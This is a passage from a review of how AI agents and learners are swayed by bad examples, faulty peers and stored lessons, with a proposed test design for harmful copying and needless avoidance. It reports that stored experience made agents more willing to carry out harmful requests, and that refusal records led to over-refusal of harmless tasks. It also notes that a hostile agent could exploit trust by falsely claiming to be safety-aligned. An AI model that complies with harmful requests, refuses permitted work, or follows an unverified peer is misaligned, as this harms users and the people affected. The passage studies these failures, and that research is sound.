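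Enkhbayar also proposes an internal mechanism, based on a different model, Gemma-2-2B. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activity into features people can often interpret, identified a feature associated with running code. The feature's strength was 150 to 180 when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model does not distinguish describing a flaw from committing one. However, the model was writing flawed code both with and without the warning, so similar activity is not surprising. A better test would compare writing flawed code with describing it in words.

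Replacing the code with a prose description of the flaw more than halved the rate. Fine-tuning the model with the suspect features held at zero cut the rate to 0 per cent but modestly reduced the model's general coding ability. Suppressing the features only while the model wrote its answers left the rate at 88 per cent.

Safety instructions, role-play and step-by-step reasoning had no effect, but telling the model that its training might be compromised also brought the rate to zero. This contradicts the abstract's claim that prompting does not fix the problem. The prompt tests may have started from a much lower rate, though, since telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate only from 7 to 20 per cent. Enkhbayar considers the successful prompt impractical because it requires knowing about the problem and could make the model refuse too often.

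Models can learn from bad examples when training penalises those examples. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, an extra negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains on pairs of outputs and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. The label determines which output the update favours, whereas a written warning is only more text for the model to learn.

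A model can learn text from training that penalises it for producing that text. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, trained a very small model on passwords that appeared only in examples that gave it an incentive not to produce them. In one set-up, the model later guessed the passwords 13 per cent more often than chance. Designers should therefore keep secrets out of the training data, even as examples of what not to reveal.

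### Failed attempts in the context

A wrong answer can also mislead a model that merely reads it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems with one or two incorrect solutions to each, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 per cent. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52 to 18 per cent. On the same problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89 to 88 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's did not change. Both did slightly worse on some other sets.

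Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong solution influenced language models' answers even when the models were told it was wrong. They used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They represented each answer as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one answer into another. Answers written after a wrong solution were closer to it than answers written without it. Guo and colleagues' models similarly moved towards answers from a source with zero accuracy.

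One partial remedy is for the model to plan a strategy without the wrong solution, then keep only the steps that look useful. This at least doubles the computation. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error. When its context contained a wrong solution, its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 18 to 41 per cent, still below the 52 per cent it had reached with no solution provided. The training also made it worse at using correct solutions.

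Robots that retry a task can benefit from a record of their failures. In *LEAF* (2026), language-model agents controlling robots made up to three further attempts at 57 cases they had failed. They solved 14 cases when they started afresh, 22 when given images from earlier attempts, 29 when given readings of the robot's position and movement, and 36 when given the full history.

The difference is probably that the record of a failed physical attempt gives the model new information about the world, such as that a cover did not move when the robot pushed it, while a wrong solution to a mathematics problem gives it only bad reasoning to follow.

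### Turning failures into stored lessons

Many systems avoid storing whole failed attempts. *RRM* (2026) argues that a successful attempt confirms its method, but a failed one gives only a hypothesis about what went wrong. Its system stores corrections to the search process instead of the failed attempt.

An agent that stores successful actions too literally can fail when it repeats them. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) examined 93 failures by an embodied agent and found that in 41 of them the agent replayed coordinates from its memory. In a nut-tightening task, the agent stayed close to the stored coordinates in all 14 successes and all 6 failures, so following them did not guarantee success.

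Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, designed a more selective system called TQG-Exp. The model's weights stay fixed while the system builds up its lessons:

1. The agent attempts each training task eight times, four times with stored lessons and four times without.
2. A program scores every attempt for both its result and how well it went.
3. The program selects the best success from either group, along with the least bad and the worst failure among the attempts made without lessons. These failures show what the agent gets wrong unaided.
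4. The same language model compares the selected attempts and writes one to three lessons. Its instructions are to look for the earliest mistake that made failure likely. Each lesson states a principle and when to apply it, and may name the failure it prevents.
5. After several tasks of the same type, the model combines their lessons into more general ones.
6. The program compares attempts with and without the lessons to estimate how useful each lesson is. For later tasks, it retrieves lessons that are relevant and have proved useful, with a small bonus for those it has rarely tried.

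If every attempt fails, the model compares the least bad failure with the worst and writes lessons about what to avoid and correct.

The score in step 2 is a loss, so lower is better:

$$L = (1-y) + \big(1-e^{-(\ell+v+k+f)}\big).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell$ is a penalty for taking longer than usual, $v$ is the share of invalid actions, and $k$ measures repeated actions. The last penalty, $f$, is larger when the first error comes earlier.

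Suppose two attempts of average length both fail after 20 steps. One goes well until step 15, then has two invalid actions and one repetition, for a loss of 1.33. The other goes wrong at step 2 and has ten invalid actions and five repetitions, for a loss of 1.81. A score based only on results would be the same for both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on household, shopping and science tasks in text-based environments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average success rate was 58.2 per cent without stored experience, 80.8 per cent with the best existing method and 85.3 per cent with TQG-Exp. With Qwen3.5-Flash, the figures were 57.3, 76.4 and 85.0 per cent.

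They also tested a version that judged attempts and lessons only by success or failure. On the household tasks, this lowered success rates by 4 to 13 points. With this version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better when the program retrieved lessons by similarity alone, without using its estimates of their usefulness, so a poor estimate of a lesson's value can be worse than none. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that learned only from successes.

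### What failures add to successes

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) makes that comparison with GPT-5.5. The agent had to handle requests that needed several software tools, which it first had to find through a search function. After every 20 tasks, the model reviewed its attempts without seeing the correct answers and updated its lessons. It could keep up to ten lessons about what had worked and ten about what hadn't, and one attempt could supply both kinds. Each row below covers 720 task attempts.

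| Lessons available | Needed tools found | Tool calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the right tools, while lessons from successes helped it waste fewer calls. All three kinds of lessons improved the final answers, but the differences between them were not statistically significant.

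In one task, an agent without lessons ran a single broad search, missed two of the three tools it needed and invented web links. The agent with both kinds of lessons ran a separate search for each part of the request and found all three tools. The lessons from failures covered how to do better as well as what had gone wrong, which may be why they were more useful than the bad arrowheads in Nakawake and Kobayashi's experiment.

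Some systems cannot make use of failures. *ReasoningBank* (2025), which extracts general strategies from past attempts, raised its success rate on online shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent when it learned from failures as well as successes. Two older systems were designed to learn only from successes. When they were also given failures, one improved from 40.6 to 41.7 per cent and the other fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent.

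### When experience makes an agent less safe

Storing lessons from past tasks can improve an agent's work but also make it more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lessons from harmless tasks, then tested how often they carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for every model in all three tests. On a test of web-browsing agents, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

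GPT-4o's rate was 51 per cent when it built up lessons as it worked, but 38 per cent when Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with equally long general instructions, so the extra text in the context does not explain the higher rate. Giving the agent more lessons at a time made it less safe, and its safety did not recover as it gained experience.

The researchers also read cases where lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the lesson described how to carry out an ordinary step. Such lessons make the agent more ready to act but contain little about when to stop.

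In another experiment, the agents' experience included 50 harmful tasks. Records of carrying out those tasks made GPT-4o less safe. Records of refusing them largely prevented the decline, even when mixed with records of carrying them out, but they also made the agent refuse too often, so it completed fewer harmless tasks. The agent learned this needless avoidance from refusals that were correct for the harmful tasks.

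Zhang and colleagues' system scores task completion, so it would count a correct refusal as a failure, and the model might then write a lesson against refusing. A lesson that made the agent skip a safety check could also get a high usefulness score because it saved steps. Designers should record justified refusals separately and include safety violations in the score.

### Following peers that are wrong

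Language-model agents often see one another's answers before giving their own. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers without any reasons, then answered again.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a correct answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when the peers disagreed. When all six were right, models corrected a wrong answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when they disagreed.

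But when the peers disagreed, three of them gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer was already the most popular, so there was less room for improvement when all six peers were right. The models also differed greatly. Qwen2.5-7B almost always went along with unanimous peers, abandoning 96 per cent of its correct answers and correcting 98 per cent of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18 per cent and corrected 5 per cent. Qwen therefore follows any unanimous group, rather than being especially easy to mislead.

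Following a unanimous group can be reasonable if its members reach their answers independently. With two possible answers and peers that are each right 60 per cent of the time, six independent peers that agree multiply the odds on their answer by $(0.6/0.4)^6$, or about 11. If five of them copied the sixth, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Peers built on the same model may make the same mistakes even without copying. An agent needs to know where its peers' answers came from before it counts them as separate evidence.

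When their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models were misled 64 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step cut this to 37 per cent, and asking them to reconsider their answer cut it to 41 per cent. Both methods also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Qu and colleagues recommend checking peers' answers against the task instead of counting votes.

Group labels can change which peers a model follows. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers that all made the same mistake. Models adopted the mistake 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7 per cent when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even with meaningless labels, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed "Group Green" only 4.2 per cent of the time.

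Adding a peer with the correct answer did not reliably help. When the mistaken majority was from the model's own group and the correct peer was from another, the model adopted the mistake 21.4 per cent of the time, more often than with no correct peer. Step-by-step reasoning halved the rate at which the model adopted mistakes from unlabelled peers and removed most of the group effects.

Distrusting another group improved accuracy in these tests because the majority was always wrong. A model that ignores Group Green because of its name would also ignore it when it was right. Models also followed mistaken peers more when those peers were labelled "safety-aligned" (19.6 per cent) than when they were labelled as not safety-aligned (6.2 per cent). A hostile agent could exploit this by claiming to be safety-aligned where nobody checks the claim.

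### Teams with a faulty member

A wrong answer can do more damage when other agents build on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into six kinds of team built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in teams where work passed down a line, 10.5 per cent where members talked as equals, and 5.5 per cent where a higher-level agent oversaw others that discussed the task. Huang and colleagues think the overseer helped because it saw several versions of the answer. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of team structure, because two of the less resilient teams did only coding, the task most affected by errors.

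They also tried letting every agent challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the performance lost by the two most vulnerable teams.

An overseer is less useful when messages go missing. In one set of tests in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), losing a message at a particular stage reduced success to zero in teams with an overseer and in teams that worked in sequence, while teams of equals still succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time. An overseer can reject a wrong answer if it has others to compare it with, but it may be unable to recover information that never arrives. Across 1,408 cases with communication faults, switching to a team of equals fixed 19 to 27 per cent of failures, while switching to a different language model fixed less than 5 per cent.

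Comparing answers also helps less when every agent starts from the same false information. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports that an error in the shared task description reduced accuracy more than an error given to one agent. In the warehouse, if all ten robots receive the same wrong map, their reports will agree, so the error is harder to catch than if only one robot had it.

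Detecting an error helps little unless an agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Most runs contained evidence that the agents could have used to stop the failure. Agents detected a fault in about a third of the runs, but they never removed the bad information or undid its effects. A team therefore needs a rule for what to do after detecting a fault, such as returning to the last state that an agent has checked against the environment.

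### Training with partners that exploit the agent

Some partners give correct information but take advantage of the agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied this in social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. Ordinary reinforcement learning made language models more opportunistic, and the trained agents could exploit even advanced commercial models.

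Piche and colleagues instead adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. Roughly, it encourages actions that benefit the partner when past exchanges have gone well for the agent, and discourages such actions when past exchanges have gone badly. The resulting agents earned more as a group across several games while resisting exploitation by greedy partners. In one game, Trust-and-Split, players had to communicate in ordinary language to do well.

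This kind of training teaches an agent how to respond to a partner's conduct, which is different from judging whether the partner's statements are true. A robot might learn to stop giving its turn at the charger to a rival that never returns the favour, yet still believe the rival's message that the ramp is dry.

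## Testing for harmful copying and for needless avoidance

A robot that wrongly believes a rival's message that the ramp is dry will slide into the racking and discover the error. If the false message is that the ramp is oily, the robot will take the detour and arrive safely, so it will never learn that the ramp was dry. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes the same two errors in animals, some of which approach things that harm them while others avoid things that would benefit them.

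Needless avoidance persists because avoiding something also cuts off the information that would show it to be harmless. Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Suppose each of 20 good ramps has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor slip. A robot that tries each ramp once and permanently gives up on any where it slips will lose about two good ramps. But if a bad ramp goes well the first time, the robot will use it again and soon correct its mistake. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose a poor-looking option less often instead of abandoning it.

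### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term *learning trap* for a false belief that survives even extensive experience. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, adapted the 2018 task to test whether watching someone else helps people escape such a trap.

Participants saw cartoon bees one at a time and chose to approach or avoid each one. A friendly bee gave 1 point and a dangerous one took away 5. Avoiding a bee changed nothing and gave no information. The bees varied in antennae, wings, legs and body pattern, which made 16 different bees. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features together, such as spots and antennae. These are the results of four possible rules if each bee appears once:

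| Rule | Friendly bees approached | Stings | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach every bee | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| Avoid bees with both spots and antennae | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Avoid all spotted bees | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Avoid every bee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who avoids all spotted bees misses a third of the friendly ones but never gets stung, so everything they experience fits their rule. In Rich and Gureckis's original experiment, about 45 per cent of people settled on a rule that used only one of the two features, and about 20 per cent found the correct rule. Two later replications succeeded, one with a somewhat smaller effect.

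### Escaping by watching someone else

Budiono and colleagues ran three experiments with 552 people in total. Participants first learned alone. Some then did another 64 trials in which they saw a partner's choice after making their own, but not whether the partner got stung. The others continued alone. In the first experiment the partner was another participant, and in the second it was a program that followed a fixed rule. The third also used a program, but participants first read a description of its rule.

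The table shows how many trapped people had found the correct rule by the end.

| Experiment | Partner used the correct rule | Partner used the other one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 1 of 7 | No reliable improvement |
| Program | A third | Under 10% |
| Program, with its rule described | 80% | About 30% |

None of the trapped people who continued alone in the second and third experiments found the correct rule. The first experiment had too few suitable pairs to show much.

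A partner with the other false rule could have been just as useful as one with the correct rule. If one person avoids all spotted bees and the other avoids all bees with antennae, the only bees that both avoid are the dangerous ones. But the learner has to combine the two rules to benefit from this. More than 15 per cent of the trapped people who read the other false rule adopted it in place of their own, which left them in a different trap.

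In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025) had 324 people watch 32 of a demonstrator's choices without making any of their own in between. Nearly 40 per cent of trapped people escaped after watching a demonstrator who used the correct rule, and around 30 per cent after watching one who used the other false rule. The first figure is close to the one-third that Budiono and colleagues found, but the second is much higher than their 10 per cent. Hayes and colleagues suggest that uninterrupted watching made the demonstrator's rule easier to work out. Their bees also had three features instead of four, which may have helped.

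A demonstrator with a false rule did not mislead people who already knew the correct one, but people who had not settled on any rule often moved towards the one they saw. In the first of the two experiments, 48 per cent of those who watched a demonstrator use a one-feature rule ended up using one. A harmful demonstrator may therefore do most damage before the learner has a rule of its own.

### Understanding the partner's rule

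*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner use the correct rule. The main obstacle was working out the rule from the partner's choices. A leading model of social learning did not predict this.

*How does social learning affect trapped learners?* (2025), a shorter paper by the same researchers, states that trust was not the main obstacle. Trapped people who correctly inferred a partner's optimal rule nearly always adopted it. They may have been better learners in general, but the jump from a third to 80 per cent when participants could read the rule supports the same explanation.

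The conclusion is weaker for partners with a false rule, because about 70 per cent of trapped people failed to find the correct rule even after reading the partner's rule. Budiono and colleagues suggest that such a partner may look incompetent because it avoids bees the learner knows are friendly. The learner also has to risk a sting to learn whether the bees it avoids are safe.

This suggests that showing a robot a few examples of other robots using dry ramps may not be enough to stop it from needlessly avoiding ramps. Sending the rule as well, such as "avoid oily ramps", may help more.

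### Five ways to train the same learner

Testing for both errors requires training the same learner several times with the same starting networks, buildings and amount of practice, changing only the demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | This is the baseline |
| Competent, with the learner's aims | None | The benefit of good examples |
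| Random | None | The effect of company and useless examples |
| Competent, with opposed aims | Random | The use of information in harmful choices |
| Competent, then harmful from halfway | Competent throughout | The speed at which the learner revises its trust |

The test with a competent demonstrator comes first because a learner that ignores everyone will pass every test with a harmful one. If good examples do not help the learner, the other results are weak evidence of how it judges its sources. The task must also leave room for learners to improve by learning from others, unlike the 2025 open-world game, where learners working alone nearly matched the experts.

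A learner that comes to more harm with an opposed demonstrator than with a random one is probably copying. If the harm is about the same, the learner is probably ignoring the demonstrator. If it comes to less harm and still uses the harmless routes, it has learned what to avoid. Lee and colleagues put similar, unrelated and opposed peers in the same simulation, which is a good test of whether a learner can tell its sources apart but makes it hard to know which peer caused a given mistake. A tester could start with one demonstrator at a time and then try mixtures, including groups with a hostile majority.

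A random demonstrator cannot replace the baseline in which the learner acts alone. In *Social Learning from Incomplete Information in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Ortmann and Luhmann, 2023), 72 students chose repeatedly between two options. Some saw how often a partner switched options, but not which one the partner chose. These students switched on 27 per cent of trials when the partner was random, and on 13 per cent when the partner was close to optimal and rarely switched. The extra exploration did not help them work out how the rewards behaved. A random robot could similarly make a learner explore more without teaching it anything about the ramps.

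The tester also has to decide whether the learner sees outcomes. *Whom Do We Prefer to Learn From in Observational Reinforcement Learning?* reports that most people preferred to learn from consistent demonstrators, while those who preferred erratic ones relied more on the rewards they saw the demonstrators get. Even a robot that acts randomly is useful to a learner that sees it crash. If the learner will see crashes in use, it is worth running the test both with and without visible outcomes.

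The demonstrators' colours and names should also change between runs, so that the learner cannot pass the test by distrusting a particular colour or name. The building should contain a hazard that no demonstrator visits, because a learner trained only to act differently from a bad demonstrator may go straight to it.

### What to measure

**Harm during and after training.** A learner that is safe after training may still have wrecked many robots during it. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), reinforcement learners typically needed several air blasts before they avoided a predator, whereas mice avoided it after one. The researchers note that the mice's caution evolved over millions of years. The amount of testing also matters, because zero crashes in $n$ independent trips rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates above about $3/n$. A clean record over 1,000 trips is therefore compatible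 with a rate of three crashes per thousand.

**Regret.** If $r_t^*$ is the expected reward of the best available action at time $t$ and $r_t$ that of the action taken, regret over $T$ steps is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

In the bee task, approaching a dangerous bee adds 5 to regret and avoiding a friendly one adds 1. Regret therefore counts both errors, but a total of 20 could come from approaching four dangerous bees or avoiding twenty friendly ones.

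**How often the learner follows each source.** Counting how often two robots agree is misleading, because two competent robots will both take the detour on an oily day without either copying the other. A better method is to stage the same situation twice, on a ramp the learner has never tried, and change only what the demonstrator does:

$$F = P(\text{ramp} \mid \text{demonstrator took ramp}) - P(\text{ramp} \mid \text{demonstrator took detour}).$$

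If the learner takes the ramp 70 per cent of the time after seeing the demonstrator take it, and 40 per cent of the time after seeing it take the detour, $F$ is +0.3. A positive score means copying, zero means ignoring and a negative score means doing the opposite. The tester should use a saved copy of the learner with training switched off, so that the test does not change the learner.

**The time to stop following a source that has changed** is the number of trips between the change and the point where $F$ falls to zero or below and stays there. Some delay is unavoidable. With SCALE's update rule, for example, a peer's estimated correlation that starts at +0.6 takes 14 trials to cross zero if all new evidence points to −0.6. The real delay would probably be longer, because SCALE also compares results from before the change. The tester should record how many of the source's bad choices the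 learner could see during the delay, and should report runs in which the learner never stopped following the source instead of leaving them out of the average.

Hayes and colleagues measured the share of bees that people approached, which can show whether they left harmless options unused. Following the correct rule means approaching 75 per cent of the bees, while following a one-feature rule means approaching 50 per cent. Among people trapped in a false rule, those who watched choices based on the correct rule approached 64 per cent afterwards, compared with 50 per cent for those who watched choices based on their own false rule. The 64 per cent is an average over people who escaped the trap and people who didn't, so testers should look at individual runs too.

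A robot may skip a harmless option because another is better, as when a detour is quicker than a dry ramp. The tester should therefore offer each harmless option in a situation where it is clearly the best choice, for example by closing the detour. It is also useful to clean an oily ramp after training and see whether the learner ever uses it again.

Reducing harmful copying can increase needless avoidance, and vice versa. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, found that young children explored more than adults in a learning-trap task and learned its true structure better, but such exploration can also lead to losses. A designer who reports only crashes will favour learners that explore too little.

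### An invented example

Suppose a simulated building has eight ramps, two of them oily. On each trip, the robot comes to one ramp and can take it or go around. It scores 1 point for a delivery by a dry ramp, 0.9 for a delivery by the detour, and −50 for a crash. The opposed robot takes only the oily ramps. After training, the tester switches learning off and runs 1,000 trips, 125 for each ramp. A robot that took every dry ramp and went around every oily one would average 0.975 points per trip.

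The figures below are invented. Each is an average over 20 training runs.

| Demonstrator | Average reward in test | Crashes in training | Crashes in test | Following score $F$ | Dry ramps unused, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 14 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Competent | 0.96 | 3 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Random | 0.86 | 15 | 2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Opposed | 0.90 | 9 | 0 | 0.0 | 6 |
| Turns harmful midway | 0.91 | 11 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |

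The learner clearly benefits from a competent robot demonstrator and ignores a random one. When the competent robot turns harmful, the learner eventually stops following it, but crashes eight more times in training than when the robot stays competent.

With the opposed robot, the learner earns more than it does alone and never crashes in the test. Its regret is 75 points, compared with 114 for the lone learner. But it needlessly avoids all six dry ramps. It saw the opposed robot crash on oily ramps and learned to avoid all ramps, much as people who met dangerous bees with spots and antennae learned to avoid all spotted bees.

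The following score $F$ supports this reading. If the learner had worked out the opposed robot's habits, it would take a new ramp more often after seeing that robot go around it, and $F$ would be negative. Instead, the learner takes the detour regardless of what the other robot does.

Average reward falls only slightly because the detour earns just 0.1 points less than a dry ramp. If the detour were closed and the robot could instead wait and earn 0 points, a perfect robot would average 0.75 points per trip, while this one would wait at every ramp and earn nothing.

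### The same fault in language-model agents

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 20 new text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. Its stored instructions later included a rule never to attempt any fusion of that tier or the next. The rule excluded combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

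The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over five rounds. These scores look like those of an agent that has learned the game, and they don't reveal the untried fusions. Li and colleagues present the case as an illustration and do not estimate how common the problem is.

Which model does best overall also depends on the measure. Among 11 models running in the same software, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most from its first rounds to its last. None of these measures shows how many options an agent has wrongly ruled out.

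This fault is easier to find in stored rules than in a neural network, because a tester can read the rules. For each rule that forbids something, the tester can count how many of the forbidden actions the agent has tried. Li and colleagues suggest linking every rule to the interactions behind it, so that the agent can revise the rule when new evidence arrives. The gem agent's ban would then have been linked to one failed fusion.
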